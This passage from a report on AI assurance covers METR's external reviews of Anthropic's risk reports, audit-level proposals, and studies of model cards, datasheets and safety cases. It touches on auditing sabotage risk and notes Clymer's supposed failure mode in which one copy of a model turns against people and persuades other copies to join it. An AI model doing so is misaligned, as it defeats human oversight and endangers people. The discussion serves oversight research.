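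The reviews in the table covered different models and different sections of the reports, so comparing them can't establish that more access leads to more serious disagreement. How much a company wants to hide also depends on the subject. A reviewer can discuss most of the evidence on sabotage without revealing how to build a better model, but evidence on the pace of research consists largely of trade secrets. The heavy redactions in November may therefore have been due as much to the topic as to the depth of METR's access.

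The changes within each review are better evidence, because the model and the topic stay the same while METR learns more. These changes went in both directions. Private information removed several of METR's objections in March and made the risk look lower in May. It exposed an error in October 2025, and in November it made the company's public account look too cautious about the speed of its research. The results are less one-sided than one would expect if companies withheld only bad news.

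Anthropic's right of veto over the earlier reviews is less worrying because Anthropic let METR say publicly during the March and May reviews that they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared. METR also said it wanted to move towards terms that allow redaction but not a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October 2026. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

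### How much access an audit needs

METR's arrangements varied from one review to the next, so it is hard for readers to judge how much to rely on a given review. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, would address this by grading audits on a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents cannot be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential.

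On such a scale, METR's November assessment would fall well short of the top. It lasted less than three months, relied on data that Anthropic supplied, and let the company decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped one planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The company may have had a good reason, but an auditor who had to rule out deception could not let the company choose which checks to drop.

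A label such as "level 2" would help buyers and regulators who cannot judge an audit for themselves. But it would describe how thorough the audit was, not its findings, and companies would probably advertise the level as if it were a safety grade.

Access to data also helps only if the auditor can process it. At one minute each, METR's team would have needed about 77 person-years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks could read about 66,000 of them, or 0.7%. An auditor therefore needs a lot of computing power so that AI models can do most of the reading.

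METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse data. This arrangement is practical, since a nonprofit might struggle to find the money elsewhere. It would be a problem in an investigation of whether those same models behave badly, because the auditor would be relying on them to analyse the evidence. Rechecking a sample with a competitor's model would be a cheap precaution.

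### Evaluators who work inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Under the White House Accord, companies are choosing and hiring their own auditors.

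Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents. METR's experience partly supports him. Staff could explain what the numbers meant and suggest causes that METR might have overlooked. One person told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI's help.

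But employees can be wrong about their own company. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated a twofold speedup in the company's progress. Both estimates could be right, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a training run, but an auditor who had only talked to staff might have badly overestimated the company's pace. The survey of 16 employees had a similar weakness. Interviews seem most useful for finding out which records to ask for.

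Lilian Edwards, a scholar of technology law, has warned of capture, in which the people meant to check a company come to share its interests. An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices gets to know its staff and may hope to return. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Wijk and colleagues had admitted a similar pressure in their study of the Hugging Face break-in.

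METR's record is some evidence against capture. It publicly called the evidence in one of Anthropic's reports inadequate and, about two weeks before a planned share sale, contradicted the company's account of how fast it was moving. But it accepted Anthropic's conclusion on catastrophic risk in all four reviews in the table. An honest evaluator would also have done so if the risk was low, so the agreement alone doesn't show whether METR was lenient.

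*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a better answer to the problem. Cotra, one of the investigators of the break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also see which evaluators were competent, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

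She also objects more broadly to the current interest in auditing, because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outsiders to spend less time checking safety cases and more time producing new evidence, as scientists do. Her other reason for publishing this evidence is that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.

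Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment, so readers could not judge the evaluators in the way she recommends. Cotra had expected some redaction and accepts that companies will redact trade secrets. Her argument works well for safety practices, such as how a company isolates its tests, because a competitor who copies the details makes everyone safer. It works less well for measurements of how fast a company's research is accelerating, because the details outsiders need to check the estimate are often the ones that would help a competitor catch up.

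## How people write, read and use assurance documents

METR could question the people who wrote Anthropic's reports, but most readers have only the document. A document can make a system safer only if the writer records something true and important, a reader notices it and decides differently because of it, and that decision removes some danger. Researchers have run small experiments on writing and larger ones on how people respond to information about a model. The evidence on how documents affect safety and decisions inside companies is mostly interviews, case studies and expert opinion.

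### Whether templates change what people write

Hugging Face displays each model's description under the heading "Model Card" and offers developers training material on how to write one. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) found in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that this does little by itself. The 50 cards they sampled contained about as much of the recommended information as descriptions that developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had written without mentioning model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed bias or ethics. Companies, and GitHub developers who had chosen to write a model card, covered more of the recommended topics, but people who choose to use a template may already be more careful.

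To test a stronger prompt, Bhat and colleagues built a tool that sits beside a data scientist's code and lists the sections of a model card, with short descriptions and links to good examples. It also warns about empty sections before exporting the card. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to work with or without the tool. All of them had shared at least one model before. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand and received code with an incomplete card containing three errors planted by the researchers. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, the participants chose a model and completed its card, then built another model and updated the documentation.

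| Result | With the tool (8 people) | Without it (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| People who kept the card consistent with the notes in the code, first task | 6 | 2 |

Two of the three people who wrote about ethics noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third described its possible effect on two particular groups. Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would encourage this kind of reflection. All three people had the tool, but if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the group with the tool. The tool improved consistency largely because its design keeps the card's text and the notes in one place.

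The planted errors matter more for assurance because they test whether the card is true. The tool made no visible difference to them, but with only eight people in each group, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also can't show how well prompts work in an ordinary job, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. They also didn't measure whether writing about race led anyone to build a different model.

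### What readers notice

The same experiment was also a small test of how carefully people read. All 16 participants could see the code and correct anything in the card, but together they fixed only 19 of the 48 planted errors, or 40%. The errors concerned the software library, the model's settings and the description of the data. A buyer who couldn't see the code could not have found them.

Documents can help readers notice problems that the writer has described honestly. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other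 engineers. Mentioning a problem to a researcher is easier than mentioning it to a manager who wants to launch, but the study is still good evidence that people read such documents and think differently afterwards.

A stated accuracy figure can also affect how much readers trust a model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach let members of the public revise their own predictions after seeing a model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in the model, and the effect of the stated figure could change with what they observed. A figure in a model card can therefore influence readers even if it is wrong, and readers who never see the model's mistakes have no evidence with which to correct it.

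More information can make people worse at finding faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people made predictions with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its answer, while others saw only the answer. Seeing the calculation did not lead people to follow the model more closely, and it made them less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants were not experts, and a display of a model's workings is much simpler than a safety case. Even so, a developer should not assume that making a safety case longer will help a regulator find its faults.

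Some designers have tried shorter or livelier formats. Arnold and colleagues describe interactive model cards, and consumer-style labels that tell laypeople when to prefer human judgement. A good test of a label would offer buyers a sound model and one with a serious documented fault, and compare how many choose the faulty one with and without the label. Liang and colleagues tested fuller cards but measured only downloads, so their experiment couldn't show whether people made better choices.

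### What it means for a safety case to "work"

Safety engineers have used structured arguments for decades, so one might expect them to know by now whether the arguments help. NASA sponsored a study of the question, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). It identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases:

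- They succeed where they suit the system.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They give a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt, and the evidence for them is also indirect. Habli and colleagues point out that the study relied entirely on published literature, very little of it systematic, and on interviews in which people described their own work. Such interviews can establish that engineers find safety cases useful, but not how many hazards they would have found without them.

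Interviews are better at showing how a safety case might help. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including two software developers and two assessors from a US federal agency. Seven valued the clear structure of a safety case as a way to communicate. One assessor said it helped reviewers be specific about a problem, so that manufacturers understood what the agency was looking for. Three interviewees, including both developers, said that safety cases made them think about safety more rigorously. A safety analyst described writing an assumption down and only then asking whether anybody had evidence for it.

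In a follow-up survey, the participants rated both benefits at 3.86 out of 5 for importance. The decimals imply that only seven people answered. Their most serious complaint was that large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, and the next was that they are hard to keep up to date when the software changes. Some worried that a manufacturer could overlook or omit an awkward part of the argument.

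Seven of the nine advised starting the safety case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues write that this advice appears repeatedly in the safety literature but that few follow it. If a safety case becomes the "shelf-ware" Kelly complained about, it can't influence the engineer who modifies the system three years later.

*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* is a case study of an education service called Aspen, whose team revised its assurance case throughout the system's life, including while recovering from failures. The team had no regulator to satisfy, so people with competing interests checked the arguments. The revisions helped them share problems across stages of the work. The paper also predicts that this approach will make the service more dependable in the long term.

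### How to test the effect on safety

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would go further. Teams working on aircraft software would document it with a structured safety case, a table of hazards, or the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first measure how well the engineers understood and controlled the ways software faults could cause accidents, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

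Two of their hypotheses are especially relevant to AI. The first is that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference for well-understood software, such as the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but might reduce the number of safety events for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, a safety case would be most valuable for the least familiar systems, such as new frontier models. The second is that too much formality could hinder communication and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise.

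The main obstacle is cost, since a company would have to do expensive work more than once to make a comparison, and Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would agree. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that the process of developing a safety case varies so widely between fields that a result from railways might not hold for hospitals. Habli and colleagues therefore think observational case studies are more practical. Such a study could show whether engineers change a design when someone finds a contradiction in its safety case, and whether that depends on the person's status. They also point out that most other safety activities lack evidence of effectiveness, so a company that dropped safety cases for this reason would have trouble finding a better-supported replacement.

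### Keeping track of doubts

Much of the difficulty in maintaining a safety case concerns defeaters, which are doubts about the case. In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Usman Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University explain that teams record defeaters inconsistently. An engineer who inherits a safety case may not know who raised a doubt, why someone dismissed it, or what change should reopen it. Some published defeaters also amount to "unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to be useful.

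Gohar's team used 46 papers to identify 16 criteria for good records, and designed a form with 24 fields. One of their examples concerns a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and must detect other aircraft on its own. The table gives shortened versions of their entries.

| Question | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | That the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards in the air. When its sensors disagree, it can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore" |
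| Why does it matter? | The safety argument assumes that combining sensors improves reliability, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors |
| Who raised it? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When does it happen? | In glare near the horizon or partial cloud; on 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where is the fault? | In the software that combines the sensors' data and estimates confidence |
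| How did the team respond? | It limits the camera's movement so that it doesn't point too close to the sun. Not all drones can do this, and some risk of missing an aircraft remains |

This gives a new engineer much more information than "unless the sensors disagree". For example, the engineer can see that limiting the camera's movement deals with sun glare but not radar clutter, which the full card also lists as a cause. But a completed form can still contain mistakes. The card numbers the disputed claim C3.2, but it is G1.2 in the accompanying text, which could send a maintainer to the wrong part of the argument.

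Evaluation of the cards is at an early stage. Gohar's team filled them in for the drone and for a molecular circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards covering seven systems. In the molecular example, filling in the cards revealed assumptions about reaction speeds that were unstated in the original argument. *Defeater Cards* leaves user studies to future work. In one useful study, researchers would change the system, give two groups of engineers the same safety case, show only one group the cards, and count how many of the affected arguments each group found.

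The cards would also add work. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case listed 20 defeaters. At 24 fields each, that would make 480 entries to recheck whenever the model changed. Software could fill in most of the basic fields, such as the date and version, but a person would have to work out the rest.

### When language models write the documents

A language model could fill in 480 fields within minutes. Arnold and colleagues reviewed documentation formats from 2018 to 2023 and found that people had to complete 78% of them by hand, and that only 7% needed little or no human effort. Faster drafting could help a lot in keeping documents up to date, because a company that releases a model every few weeks can't spend six months on each report, the time Bowman's team took for its first.

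Readers have been able to treat a thorough document as a sign of care, because it took a lot of work to write. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of careful developers but only 30% of careless ones produce a thorough safety case. A reader who sees one can be 75% confident that its developer is careful. If language models let 90% of careless developers produce one too, a thorough safety case is no longer a sign of care, and the reader can be only 50% confident, the same as before seeing it.

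Readers would then have to rely on things that are still hard to produce. In a few seconds, a model can describe a month of attacks by outside testers, but somebody has to run the tests before there are logs to inspect. Anthropic's staff found a missing incident while gathering records for METR, and could not have found it by improving a description of the records they already had.

Automation could also remove some of the benefit to the writer. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote them. A language model with access to Anthropic's systems might have found the problem with file permissions faster than Bowman's team did, but without that access it might have written a plausible sentence about permissions and missed the problem.

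It seems safer to use language models to criticise a safety case than to write one, because an engineer can discard a bad objection in a few minutes, while a false reassurance may stay in the document for years. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) reported initial results for two systems, in which language models found defeaters that experts already knew and some feasible new ones. But engineers still have to read the objections, and language models make it much easier to pad a case with trivial ones. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording which automated tools a team used, since each has its own blind spots.

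### What safety-case researchers expect

Researchers who work on safety cases for frontier AI disagree about how much good these documents will do. An informal survey drew on published writing and on emailed answers from Joshua Clymer, who led the paper on the four kinds of safety argument, and an anonymous expert. The anonymous expert simply said yes when asked whether safety cases will have a strong positive influence on the safety of frontier AI.

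Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers, and says that working on them has improved his own. It made him consider faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people and then persuade the other copies to do the same. Greenblatt fears that safety cases will harm researchers' judgement. He accepts that they could influence what companies do, but thinks the influence would be fairly small, especially on less responsible companies.

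In practice, Clymer and Greenblatt both prefer risk reports for now. Clymer thinks developers could write comprehensive safety cases for current systems, but that publishing them takes more work than it is worth. He also thinks most people who want to help would do more good by researching alignment or control at an AI company. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks safety researchers in general focus far too much on expensive methods that companies will adopt only under strong political pressure.

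The people who hold these opinions all know the subject well, but they rely on reasoning and personal experience. None of them cites a case in which a company delayed or cancelled a release because it could not write a convincing safety case.
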